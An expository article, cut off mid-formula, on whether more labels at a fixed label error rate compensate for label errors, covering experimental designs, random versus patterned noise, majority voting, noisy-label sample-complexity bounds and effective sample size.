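# Can more correct labels make up for a fixed rate of label errors, and does model size change the answer?

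## Labels, label errors and model capacity

Supervised learning is machine learning from examples that pair an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as "cat" or "dog". Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels, and the trained model can label photographs that no person has looked at. A model whose output is always one of a fixed list of categories, or classes, is called a classifier.

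Some of the labels are wrong. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, lists human error, ambiguity, faulty annotation pipelines and sensor failures among the causes. Language models now write many labels too, and they also make errors. For example, Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a classifier for support messages on 2,818 examples in which a language model had written both the message and its label.

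The label error rate, written η (eta), is the share of training labels that are wrong. A clean label is one that is correct or that researchers treat as correct. For example, no person checked Khan and Misri's labels, and a language model from a different family disagreed with 3.5% of the answers treated as clean in their test data.

Accurate labels are expensive, especially when only a specialist can supply them, while error-prone labels are often cheap. Someone whose training set contains wrong labels can either correct them or collect many more labels with the same error rate. Collecting more makes sense only if the extra correct labels make up for the extra wrong ones.

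### Scores and wrong answer keys

Training error is the share of training examples on which a classifier's output differs from the label. On its own, it is a poor guide to how the classifier will perform on new inputs. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that for any training set there are functions that match it perfectly but give different outputs on unseen inputs. Researchers therefore also measure test error, which is the classifier's error on a test set of labelled examples held back from training.

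Test labels usually come from the same process as training labels, so some of them are wrong too. Diochnos therefore distinguishes how often a classifier is wrong about the true class from how often it disagrees with labels that may be wrong. Prediction error is the first of these, and it can differ greatly from the published error rate, which is calculated from the test labels. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 images in a test set have wrong labels. A classifier that always predicts the true class disagrees with those 100 labels and scores 90%. A classifier that has learned the labellers' mistakes and repeats every one scores 100% but has a prediction error of 10%, so anyone choosing by score alone would pick the worse classifier.

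Label errors are common in test sets. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used software to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets and paid crowd workers to check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. In the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 images, or about 6%. Experts who later reviewed images from the set, including unflagged ones, put the share closer to 20%. Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of models. On the mislabelled images alone, though, the models that agreed best with the original labels did worst against the corrected ones.

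More recent audits have found the opposite distortion, in which bad answer keys make models look less capable than they are. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists re-examine six physics benchmarks. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the auditors dealt with the flawed questions and the grading, though they kept only 116 of the 202 questions, so the two scores do not cover the same test. On three benchmarks built from public exercises, they examined 152 questions on which the grader had rejected all of the model's attempts. They traced 148 of these failures to the question, the answer key or the grader, and four to the model. In one case, the grading software rejected P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, which is equal to it.

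According to Land and Bikel (2026) in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, label errors go unnoticed for years because publishers freeze the labels at release, everyone treats them as the truth, and later benchmarks copy them. Land and Bikel found errors by looking for questions on which stronger models disagree with the answer key more often than weaker ones do. This check needs results from many models (they used 114).

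Experimenters who study label errors can start with data they trust, corrupt the training labels on purpose and leave the test labels unchanged, as Khan and Misri did. But Northcutt and colleagues note that artificial errors may not resemble the ones people make.

### Three experiments that look alike

Researchers have studied the effect of wrong labels with three designs, and a result from one can be badly misleading about another.

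In a replacement experiment, the size of the training set stays fixed and the experimenter swaps some correct labels for wrong ones, so each added wrong label means one fewer correct label. Khan and Misri ran this kind of experiment, overwriting 548 of their 2,818 labels at a 20% error rate.

In a dilution experiment, the experimenter keeps every clean example and adds wrongly labelled ones. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, added up to 100 randomly labelled images of handwritten digits for each clean one, and their best network still classified more than 90% of test images correctly. At the highest ratio, the label error rate was about 89%, because a random label is correct one time in ten and so about 11 of every 101 labels were correct.

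In a growth experiment the whole set gets bigger while the error rate stays the same, so right and wrong labels both multiply.

| Experiment | What the experimenter does | Right labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Makes 10% of 1,000 clean labels wrong | 1,000 → 900 | 0 → 100 |
| Replacement | Makes 10% of 10,000 clean labels wrong | 10,000 → 9,000 | 0 → 1,000 |
| Dilution | Adds wrong labels to 1,000 clean ones until 10% of the set is wrong | 1,000 → 1,000 | 0 → 111 |
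| Dilution | Adds wrong labels to 10,000 clean ones until 10% of the set is wrong | 10,000 → 10,000 | 0 → 1,111 |
| Growth | Goes from 1,000 to 10,000 examples with 10% wrong throughout | 900 → 9,000 | 100 → 1,000 |

When a dataset grows at a fixed error rate, it gains both correct and wrong labels, and the ratio between them stays the same. For example, adding 9,000 labels to a dataset with a 10% error rate adds 8,100 correct labels and 900 wrong ones, so there are still nine correct labels for each wrong one.

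The same training set can appear in experiments with different designs. A set with 900 correct and 100 wrong labels could be the end of a replacement experiment that began with 1,000 correct labels, the end of a dilution experiment that began with 900, or the start of a growth experiment. The experimenter holds something different constant in each design, and that determines what the result can be compared with.

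Rolnick and colleagues criticized earlier studies for raising the share of wrong labels and cutting the number of right ones at the same time, and concluded that losing right labels does more damage than gaining wrong ones. Khan and Misri's results show that this does not always hold. Their classifier reached 87.0% accuracy when trained on only 2,108 clean examples, no worse than the 86.9% it reached with all 2,818. When they made 20% of the full set wrong at random, accuracy fell to 83.5%. That set still had 2,270 right labels, more than the smaller clean set, so the loss of right labels explains none of the drop. The results on reduced and corrupted data each come from a single run, but the gap is well outside the test's sampling error of roughly one point.

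### Slips, misunderstandings and lookalikes

Random errors are label errors that affect every example with the same probability, independently of one another. For example, a person sorting photographs sometimes hits the key next to the one they meant, regardless of what the photograph shows, and may hit a different wrong key the next time. Random errors are symmetric when all the wrong classes are equally likely.

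Patterned errors are label errors that depend on the input or repeat in one direction, so they are consistent with each other. For example, an annotator who is asked to mark urgent messages but takes "urgent" to mean "angry" would mislabel every polite report of a failed server, no matter how many messages they labeled.

Confusable-pair errors are a special case of patterned errors in which the wrong label is always the class most easily mistaken for the right one. For example, a volunteer labelling bird photographs might label some ravens as crows but never as flamingos. In Khan and Misri's data, questions about logging in were mislabelled as questions about passwords. Experimenters usually choose at random which examples to mislabel and fix only which wrong label each class receives. *Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision* (2026) uses the same construction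 under the name "asymmetric noise". Theorists have formal models for all these types of error, from random classification noise to instance-dependent noise.

The type of error can matter as much as the rate. With 20% of labels wrong, Khan and Misri lost 3.4 points of accuracy to symmetric errors and 7.4 points to confusable-pair errors. They attribute the larger loss to the fact that "the corrupted rows agree with each other". This is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate that cause, because the wrong labels also named a similar class and no run sent the errors to a fixed but dissimilar one. Khan and Misri also used the test data to identify the confusable classes, and they concede that this could exaggerate the gap but not shrink it.

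Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, split human labelling errors by source. Some are momentary, as when a tired annotator marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" true on one occasion and false on another. Others come from the annotator, as when someone without medical knowledge rejects a true claim about vitamin D each time it comes up. Others come from the item, when it is unclear enough to mislead everybody. Chew and colleagues then analysed 500 sentence pairs that four annotators had labelled, and found that errors clustered by item, by annotator and by labelling round. Ambiguous items were about nine times as likely to get a wrong label. That figure is partly circular, since they identified the ambiguous items from the annotations themselves, but the clustering alone is hard to explain by purely random slips. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent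 Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) likewise treats errors that depend on the input as the usual case in practice.

An average error rate can therefore hide large differences between kinds of examples. Suppose a set of 1,000 photographs has 800 sharp ones, 20 of them with wrong labels, and 200 blurred ones, 80 of them with wrong labels. The label error rate is 10% overall, but the local error rate, meaning the share of wrong labels among examples of one kind, is 2.5% for sharp photographs and 40% for blurred ones.

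### Capacity, interpolation and the floor

A model's capacity is the range of functions it can fit. A classifier that can draw only straight lines between two classes has less capacity than one that can also draw curves. In neural networks, capacity tends to rise with the number of parameters, which are the values adjusted during training, and researchers mostly use the parameter count as a stand-in for capacity. Sterkenburg and colleagues warn that a model with few parameters can still have high capacity, since a family of sine curves with a single parameter has infinite capacity by the standard measure.

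One way to measure capacity is to train a model on random data. Such data has no patterns to learn, so the model must have stored whatever it can reproduce. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) also reports that storage grows roughly linearly with parameter count, but at about 0.8 bits per parameter in its own family of models. Parameter count therefore seems reasonable for ranking models of the same design by capacity, but unreliable for comparing different designs.

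A model with enough capacity can fit every training label exactly, including the wrong ones, which is called interpolation. Sterkenburg and colleagues recount a 2017 experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and others replaced the labels of a standard image set with random ones. Ordinary networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly but inevitably failed on the test set. When trained on the original labels, the same networks did well on both the training and test sets. Near-zero training error is therefore not evidence that the labels are correct.

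A model needs few parameters to store label errors. For 10,000 examples with two classes and 10% random errors, recording which labels are wrong takes about 4,700 bits, or about 1,300 parameters at the rate Morris and colleagues measured. This conversion is rough because they measured the rate on random sequences, not labels, but a model with billions of parameters clearly has enough capacity to store all the errors in a labelled dataset of ordinary size.

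Memorised label errors do not necessarily harm a model's predictions on new inputs. In *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, Nikolaou (2026) trained five learning methods on 4,096 examples with about 15% of the labels wrong, and all five reproduced nearly every training label. On new inputs, a method that copies the label of the nearest training example had an error rate 12.5 percentage points above that of the best possible classifier. The gap was 0.1 points for a method that takes a majority vote among similar examples and uses its stored labels only for inputs it was trained on.

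As a training set grows, prediction error typically falls quickly and then slowly towards a floor, the error that remains however much data of the same kind one adds. Wrong labels are only one possible cause of this floor. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), a study of small classifiers attached to language models, describes an error that starts at chance and falls towards a floor that depends on the size of the language model. The number of labels determines how close the error gets to that floor.

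Nobody can observe a floor directly, since that would take unlimited data. Researchers instead fit a curve to the sizes they have and extend it, which can go wrong. Khan and Misri's curve for their clean runs levels off at 99.9% accuracy. They reject that figure because their independent labeller agreed with only about 97% of the test answers, and because curves that level off at 94%, 96% or 98% fit their seven data points almost as well. To claim a floor, researchers need either a curve that has visibly flattened or an argument for why it must flatten.

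There are three views about what a growth experiment will show. The first is that harm is proportional to the error rate, so a model trained on labels that are 10% wrong will be wrong in proportion, however many labels there are. The second is that random errors cancel out as the number of labels grows, because the wrong labels vary while the correct ones agree, and prediction error falls towards the level that clean labels would give. The third is that patterned errors cause some prediction error that more labels can't remove, because wrong labels that agree with each other teach the model a wrong rule, and more data of the same kind reinforces it.

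## The view that harm is proportional to the error rate

In its strongest form, this view holds that if 1% of the training labels are wrong, the trained model will get 1% of its predictions wrong. On this view, only the share of wrong labels matters, so adding data at the same error rate doesn't help once the model has seen enough examples of everything. Adding only correct labels helps because it lowers that share. If 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, adding 1,000 correct ones lowers the error rate from 10% to 5% and so halves the harm.

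### Averages and copies

For some calculations, harm is exactly proportional to the error rate. Suppose 1% of the values in a list are each 100 too high. The mean is then 1 too high, whether the list has a thousand values or a million. Adding an equal number of correct values halves the error rate to 0.5% and the shift in the mean to 0.5. The errors have to point the same way, because if half were 100 too high and half 100 too low, they would cancel.

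A lookup table is another case. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, studied a learner that stores every labelled item and returns the stored label when the item recurs. In the basic version, all labels are correct, so the learner fails only on items it has not seen. With 1,000 equally common items, about 0.7% are still missing from the table after 5,000 examples, and almost none after 10,000. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random and the table keeps the first label it gets for each item, it will return a wrong label for about 10% of the stored items. More data will not correct these entries, because later labels never change them.

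Most inputs never repeat exactly, so a one-nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the most similar training example. As the training set grows, that example becomes so similar to the input that it almost certainly belongs to the same class, but its label is still wrong with probability η. Gao, Yang and Zhou (2016), in *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor to Random Noisy Labels*, proved for two classes and symmetric errors that the classifier's error rate approaches η if every input has one definite true class. If some inputs are ambiguous, the limit is higher. For example, if the best possible classifier would be wrong 5% of the time and 10% of the labels are wrong, the limit is between 14% and 18%.

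Neural networks can behave in much the same way. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) flipped some of the labels in image datasets, trained networks until they fitted every label, and measured their error against correct labels. As the training sets grew, the error levelled off above zero, at a value that rose by roughly one percentage point for each extra percentage point of flipped labels. This happened even in a toy task where the right answer was the same for every input.

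Harm can also be proportional to the error rate within one kind of input. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, labelled photographs as either animals or objects and then relabelled 30% of the cats as objects, which made 3% of all labels wrong. A network that fitted these labels exactly classified about 30% of new cats as objects, even though no label identified which animals were cats. It classified other animals about as well as before. For networks that fit their labels this closely, the error rate within each kind of input predicts the harm better than the average error rate does.

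*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) provides some theory behind these results. It shows that, for typical networks that fit every label, independent errors at rate ε lead to a test error of around 2ε(1−ε). At ε = 10% that is 18%, nearly twice the proportional figure, which is what one would expect if the test labels contain errors too. A classifier that is wrong on 10% of inputs will disagree with 18% of labels if a separate, independent 10% of those labels are wrong.

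The proportional view therefore describes more than a few toy learners. But Mallinar and colleagues stopped training some networks at the best point, before they had fitted the wrong labels. The error of these networks approached zero as the data grew, even with a sizeable share of labels flipped. The label error rate was the same for the networks that did fit the wrong labels, so the rate alone can't determine the harm. Even fitting every label doesn't always cause proportional harm. *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves that networks that do so keep some error when the inputs have one dimension, but that fitting the wrong labels can be harmless when the inputs have many.

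### One decision from many labels

The proportional view fails when a learner bases each decision on many labels. The simplest example is a majority vote. Suppose there are two classes, 10% of labels are wrong at random, and the learner has three labels for inputs of the same kind. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three labels are wrong. The chance of exactly two wrong labels is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.7%, and the chance of three is 0.1³, or 0.1%, for a total of 2.8%. With five labels, the chance of a wrong majority falls to 0.86%, even though the label error rate is still 10%.

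| Share of labels wrong | Error with one label | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.86% |
| 40% | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |
| 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |

Diluting the errors with clean data also works better than the proportional view predicts. Lowering the error rate from 10% to 5% cuts the error of a three-label majority from 2.8% to 0.7%, about a quarter of what it was. But when 40% of the labels are wrong, going from one label to five helps only a little, and above 50%, more labels make the result worse.

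Copying and voting differ in the same way as a mean and a median. If the two classes are 0 and 1, the majority label is the median of the labels, and a few wrong values rarely change a median. Hutter makes a similar point about the lookup table: a learner with noisy labels should predict the average or the majority instead of memorising.

Gao and colleagues proved that if a nearest-neighbour classifier takes a majority vote among k neighbours, and k grows with the training set but more slowly, its prediction error under symmetric label errors tends to the same limit as with clean labels. So with 10% of labels wrong and no ambiguous inputs, the prediction error tends to 10% for a classifier that uses one neighbour and to zero for one that uses a growing number, even when both are trained on the same data.

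That result holds only if errors are equally common in both directions. Suppose 45% of careful readers would call a support message urgent, so "not urgent" is the better answer. If annotators mistake 30% of non-urgent cases for urgent ones and never make the opposite mistake, about 62% of the labels for such messages will say "urgent", and a large majority vote will give the wrong answer. Gao and colleagues show that a large vote goes wrong only on inputs where the errors are lopsided enough to reverse the majority.

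Some learners vote among models instead of among labels. Nikolaou's experiment tested five methods that all fitted their wrong labels. A single full-depth decision tree had an error rate 13.1 percentage points above that of the best possible classifier, while a random forest, which combines the predictions of many trees, was 0.5 points above it. Different wrong labels cause each tree's mistakes, so most of those mistakes cancel out.

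Many methods also pool labels without an explicit vote, by picking the candidate rule that disagrees with the fewest training labels. Diochnos explains that random errors do not change the expected order of the candidates. If a rule is wrong about the true class with probability r, it disagrees with a noisy label with probability η + (1 − 2η)r. At η = 10%, a perfect rule disagrees with 10% of the labels and a rule that is wrong 5% of the time disagrees with 14%. With enough labels to tell the two rates apart, the learner still picks the perfect rule, and the same holds for any error rate below one half.

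### How many wrong labels a majority can survive

With more than two classes, the correct class doesn't need more than half of the labels. It only needs more than any other single class. Suppose there are K classes and the errors are symmetric. The correct class gets a share 1 − η of the labels, and each of the K − 1 wrong classes gets η/(K − 1). The correct class is in front as long as

1 − η > η/(K − 1), which is the same as η < (K − 1)/K.

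The threshold is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99% for a hundred. This is why Rolnick and colleagues' digit classifier worked with about 89% of the labels wrong: the correct digit got 11% of the labels, while each wrong digit got about 10%.

If all the wrong labels are the same class, that class gets a fraction η of the labels and the correct class gets 1 − η. The correct class then leads only while η is below 50%, however many classes there are. With ten classes and 60% of labels wrong, the correct class still leads under symmetric errors, with 40% of the labels against 6.7% for each wrong class. If all the errors go to one class, that class leads by 60% to 40%.

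Real errors usually fall in between. If the most common wrong class receives a share s of the errors, the correct class remains the most common label until the error rate reaches 1/(1 + s). If half of the errors go to that wrong class, the threshold is two thirds. The threshold applies to each kind of input separately, so some kinds can exceed theirs even when the error rate over the whole dataset is low.

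### One per cent in one place

The proportional view can also be too optimistic. Suppose 1% of a company's support messages are about gift cards, and annotators file every one of them under "billing" when they belong under "refunds". All the other labels are correct, so the label error rate is 1%. A classifier that can recognise gift-card messages will learn to misfile all of them. Its overall prediction error is 1%, as the proportional view implies, but on gift-card messages it is 100%. If these messages rise to 20% of the total after Christmas, the overall error will also rise to 20%.

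Voting can make this worse, because if most of a group's labels are wrong, the vote gets the whole group wrong. Suppose gift-card messages make up 2% of the total and annotators misfile 51% of them. About 1% of all labels are then wrong, but a classifier that follows the majority will misfile every gift-card message, so its overall error is 2%. A classifier that copied single labels would misfile only about half of them. Voting would have helped in Nakkiran and Bansal's experiment, where only 30% of the cats were mislabeled, so a vote among many cat photographs would have classified nearly all cats correctly.

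The harm depends heavily on where the wrong labels are. *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels* (2020) gives guarantees for nearest-neighbour votes under any pattern of errors, but these depend on how spread out the wrong labels are. *Deep lifts* (2026) derives a guarantee for neural networks that harm is at most proportional to the error rate, even when an adversary chooses the errors. However, the multiplying factor can be large, so 1% of wrong labels could do much more than 1% of harm. Diochnos gives a simple example in which an adversary who can corrupt a fairly modest amount of data makes a learner that picks the best-fitting rule choose a catastrophically bad one.

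### Missing evidence and false evidence

On the proportional view, each replaced label counts as one unit of harm, but the replacement both removes evidence for the right class and adds evidence for a wrong one.

Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, measured the two effects separately. The experiment used Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. Bodner included labelled examples in each request, a method called in-context learning, rather than training the model on them. The examples came from the 20 texts in a labelled pool that were most similar to the text in question, with at most three per label.

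Bodner took 1,057 texts for which the request contained exactly three correctly labelled examples. The texts came from three datasets, covering user intents, legal clauses and the choice of software tools. For each text, Bodner altered one, two or all three of the correct examples by deleting them, giving each a different wrong label, or giving them all the same wrong label. The other examples stayed the same, so each comparison was between versions of the same request.

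The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, compared with the unaltered request. Some entries are sums of the differences Bodner reports.

| Correct examples altered | Deleted | Given different wrong labels | Given the same wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 1.8 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Two of three | 5.6 | 15.0 | 21.2 |
| Three of three | 19.4 | 47.0 | 67.2 |

Mislabelling examples lowered the score by 13.1 points more than deleting them, averaged over the three rows. Both changes remove the correct evidence, so the difference is the effect of the false evidence alone. When all three examples were altered, the missing evidence accounts for 19.4 of the 47.0 points lost and the false evidence for the other 27.6. Giving the examples the same wrong label lowered the score by 13.2 points more than giving them different wrong labels, averaged over the last two rows. The number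 of wrong labels was the same, so this extra loss comes entirely from the labels agreeing with each other.

The losses are also far from proportional. If each wrong label did the same damage, the loss from mislabelling three examples would be three times the loss from mislabelling one, or about 12.6 points. The actual loss was 47.0 points. The first wrong label did little harm because two correct examples remained, roughly as one would expect from a vote.

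However, a simple count of votes does not fully explain the penalty. Bodner tried a formula that adds up the evidence for each option, weighting examples by their similarity to the text and accounting for the answer the model gives without examples. It predicted a penalty of 6.7 points for wrong labels that agree with each other, about half the actual penalty. The penalty also varied between datasets, from 4.9 points for legal clauses to 22.4 for user intents.

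These results come from prompts with a handful of examples, so they can't show what happens when a training set grows. The comparison with deletion also comes from a single model. The penalty for agreement has more support. It was 13.8 points when Bodner repeated the test on new texts, and between 2.8 and 10.1 points on six other models.

Bodner also mislabelled part of the pool from which the examples came, using similar classes as the wrong labels. On two datasets, mislabelling 10% of the pool lowered Jev's accuracy by 1.8 points and mislabelling 50% lowered it by 19.3, so the harm rose almost elevenfold when the error rate rose fivefold. When the wrong labels in the 50% condition were drawn evenly from all the other classes, the loss was 10.2 points.

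## The view that more data cancels random errors

Random errors do less harm than systematic ones, and on this view enough data removes the harm altogether. With 10% of its labels wrong, a model needs more examples than it would with clean labels, but its prediction error can still get arbitrarily close to zero, provided the correct rule is among those it can learn. Theorists have proved this for random errors in two-class problems and have worked out how much extra data is needed.

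### Why the best rule stays the best

Empirical risk minimisation picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels from a list of candidates. Angluin and Laird (1988) showed in *Learning From Noisy Examples* why random errors leave the expected order of the candidates unchanged.

A rule with prediction error r can disagree with a label in two ways:

- The rule is wrong and the label is right, which happens with probability r(1 − η).
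- The rule is right and the label is wrong, which happens with probability (1 − r)η.

If both are wrong they agree, because there are only two classes. The total is

disagreement = r(1 − η) + (1 − r)η = η + (1 − 2η)r.

Label errors therefore add η to every rule's disagreement rate and multiply the differences between rules by 1 − 2η. The rules stay in the same order as long as η is below one half.

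| Rule's prediction error | Disagreement, clean labels | 20% of labels wrong | 40% wrong | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 41% | 50% |
| 20% | 20% | 32% | 44% | 50% |

At 50% the labels are coin tosses and all rules look the same. Above 50% the order reverses, so the worst rule looks best.

The identity holds only if labels are wrong equally often where the rule is right and where it is wrong. Errors that are independent of the input guarantee this. Angluin and Laird give an example where it fails, with two inputs that are both truly positive. The rare one makes up 10% of examples and has 60% of its labels wrong, while the common one has 48% wrong. The true rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, but a rule that gets only the rare input wrong disagrees with 47.2%. Choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements therefore selects the wrong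 rule, even though most labels are right overall.

The learner does not need to know which labels are wrong, or how many. Diochnos adds that the identity holds even if none of the candidate rules is perfect. If one of them is perfect, its disagreement rate is exactly η, so with enough data the lowest disagreement rate among the candidates estimates the label error rate. If every candidate makes mistakes, the estimate is too high. In the table, a learner whose best rule is wrong 5% of the time would estimate a label error rate of 23% when the true rate is 20%.

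### How many labels are enough

With clean labels, a learner can simply discard every rule that disagrees with any example. Angluin and Laird point out that a single wrong label can ruin this method, because there may be no rule left. Counting disagreements avoids the problem, but the learner then needs enough labels to tell a good rule from a slightly worse one. Angluin and Laird proved that this many will do:

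m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η_b)²)

Here m is the number of labels, and N is the number of candidate rules, one of which must be correct. The tolerated prediction error is ε, and δ is the tolerated chance that an unlucky sample leads to a rule with a larger error. The label error rate is at most η_b, which must be below one half. With m labels, any rule that disagrees with the fewest of them has a prediction error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

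Angluin and Laird give the example of a customs official learning to spot smugglers, who accepts an error of up to 20% and wants to be 98% sure of staying within it. If the official is choosing among 1,000 rules, the formula gives 576 travellers when η_b is zero, 900 when it is 10% and 14,392 when it is 40%. Since N appears only inside a logarithm, choosing among a million rules instead of a thousand requires only 60% more travellers.

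In the proof, a rule is bad if its prediction error is at least ε. By the identity, the right rule disagrees with a share η of the labels in the long run, and a bad rule disagrees with at least η + (1 − 2η)ε, so the gap is at least (1 − 2η)ε. In a finite sample, the observed rates differ from these values by chance. But if every observed rate is less than half the gap from its long-run value, the right rule ends up below the midpoint and every bad rule above it. The rule with the fewest disagreements then cannot be bad, though it may not be the right rule.

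The sample size needed to keep the observed rates that accurate follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that limits how far an average is likely to stray. For one rule, the chance of straying by half the gap or more is at most 2 exp(−mε²(1 − 2η)²/2). For N rules, the chance that at least one strays that far is at most N times that limit. Setting this product equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound.

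The number of labels needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its width, because the typical error of an average falls with the square root of the sample size. Detecting a gap half as wide therefore takes four times as many labels. When 40% of labels are wrong, the gap is a fifth as wide as with clean labels, so detecting it takes 25 times as many.

The learner uses the limit η_b only to decide when it has enough labels, and it can find a suitable value from the data. Angluin and Laird's procedure tries 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16 and so on, halving the distance to one half each time. It draws a larger sample for each value and stops when some rule disagrees with the labels at a rate clearly below that value. Diochnos shows that the resulting limit is close enough to the actual error rate η that the number of labels still grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)².

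Many families, such as the straight lines that could divide a plane, contain infinitely many rules. For these, theorists replace the logarithm of N with the VC dimension, d, and some logarithmic factors. The VC dimension measures a family's capacity as the largest number of inputs for which the family can produce every possible assignment of labels. For straight lines in a plane, d is 3.

### What the errors cost

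The ε² in Angluin and Laird's formula is pessimistic. Philip Laird later proved a bound that grows only with 1/ε, and *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* extends it to families with VC dimension d. Up to logarithmic factors, a learner that minimises disagreements needs on the order of

d / ((1 − 2η)²ε)

labels. No other method can do much better in the worst case. Arunachalam and de Wolf (2016), in *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms*, proved that any learner needs at least a constant times this number, plus a term for the chance of failure. Their proof allows the learner to receive its examples as quantum states. Measuring such a state gives an ordinary example, so the limit applies to ordinary learners too, and they note that the best earlier bound for ordinary learners has the same form. The factor of 1/(1 − 2η)² is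 therefore a cost of the label errors themselves, which no cleverer algorithm can avoid.

D labels with an error rate of η are roughly equivalent to D(1 − 2η)² clean labels, which is their effective sample size. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025), a study of data quality in language models, derives the same formula from a correction for label errors. If the two classes are written as +1 and −1, the noisy labels of a positive example average 1 − 2η instead of 1, because the wrong labels cancel some of the right ones. Dividing by 1 − 2η restores the correct average but multiplies the variance by 1/(1 − 2η)², and it takes that many times more data to bring the variance back down.

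| Share of labels wrong | Value of each label, in clean labels | Labels needed to match 1,000 clean ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 1,563 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 2,778 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 6,250 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 25,000 |
| 45% | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 49% | 0.0004 | 2,500,000 |

By this formula, 1,000 labels with 10% wrong are only as useful as 640 clean ones, even though 900 of them are right. Finding and deleting the 100 wrong labels would be as good as adding 260 clean ones. Errors increase the number of labels needed modestly at low error rates and enormously near one half. Going from 40% wrong to 45% wrong quadruples the number needed.

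Random label errors multiply the amount of data needed to reach a given prediction error, but they don't set a minimum error. Suppose prediction error halves each time the dataset quadruples, as it does in many of these bounds. Having 10% of labels wrong then makes the error 1.25 times as high as with clean labels, at every dataset size. When clean labels would give an error of 8%, the noisy ones give 10%, a gap of 2 percentage points. With enough data for clean labels to give 0.8%, the noisy ones give 1%, and the gap falls to 0.2 points.

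Results for particular methods fit this picture. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) compares the excess error, meaning error above the best possible, of classifiers trained on noisy and on clean labels. For nearest-neighbour votes, it derives a limit for the ratio of the two excess errors as the data grows. For support vector machines, which look for a boundary with a wide gap on either side, it gives conditions under which label errors do not change how fast the error falls. The independence of the label errors matters a great deal, since *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that when an adversary chooses the errors, the best prediction error a learner can guarantee is roughly the label error rate.

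The conversion is only approximate, because the bounds behind it leave out constants. It can also overstate the value of noisy labels. If every input has one definite class, a single clean label is enough to identify the class for inputs of that kind, while even a majority of several noisy labels is sometimes wrong. *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples* (Gentile and Helmbold, 1998) also shows that, for some families of rules, a fixed rate of random errors multiplies the number of labels needed by an additional factor that grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the target error. Lowering the target error from 1% to 0.01% doubles this factor, which is small compared with the hundredfold increase in data that the stricter target requires anyway.

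### Mixing clean and noisy labels

The same reasoning covers datasets that combine clean labels with cheaper, noisier ones. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026), which is about using AI models to label medical images, counts n_g clean labels and n_w noisy ones as

n_g + λn_w

clean labels, where λ is the value of one noisy label. If the errors are independent, adding noisy labels never hurts in this model, as even a nearly worthless label has a λ slightly above zero.

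That conclusion depends on the learner giving noisy labels less weight. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 clean labels and 1,000 labels of which 45% are wrong. Applying the formula D(1 − 2η)² to each group separately gives 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000, or the equivalent of 1,010 clean labels. If the learner treats all 2,000 labels alike, 22.5% of them are wrong and the formula gives 605, which is fewer than the 1,000 clean labels alone.

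Adding more noisy labels eventually reverses this. With 80,000 of them, the pool is again as useful as the 1,000 clean labels alone, and with more it becomes more useful. If less than 25% of the added labels are wrong, they improve on the clean set from the start. So a learner that can't tell its sources apart may need the added labels to be either fairly accurate or very numerous.

### Training as if every label were right

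Many methods for noisy data try to identify the wrong labels or adjust for the error rate. The identity suggests this may be unnecessary, since the best rule already has the fewest disagreements. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this claim that also covers more than two classes and errors that depend on the input. The paper calls the method noise-ignorant empirical risk minimisation because it treats every label as correct.

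Their result uses relative signal strength, which measures how much of the right class's lead remains in the noisy labels. For example, suppose an input certainly belongs to the second of three classes, and 30% of its noisy labels are for the first class, 60% for the second and 10% for the third. The second class's lead over its closest rival has fallen from 100 percentage points to 30, so the relative signal strength is 0.3. With two classes and random errors, it is 1 − 2η for every input.

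Suppose the signal strength is above some value κ for every input. Zhu and colleagues proved that the noise-ignorant method then has an error above that of the best possible classifier by at most about

(1/κ)√(V/n),

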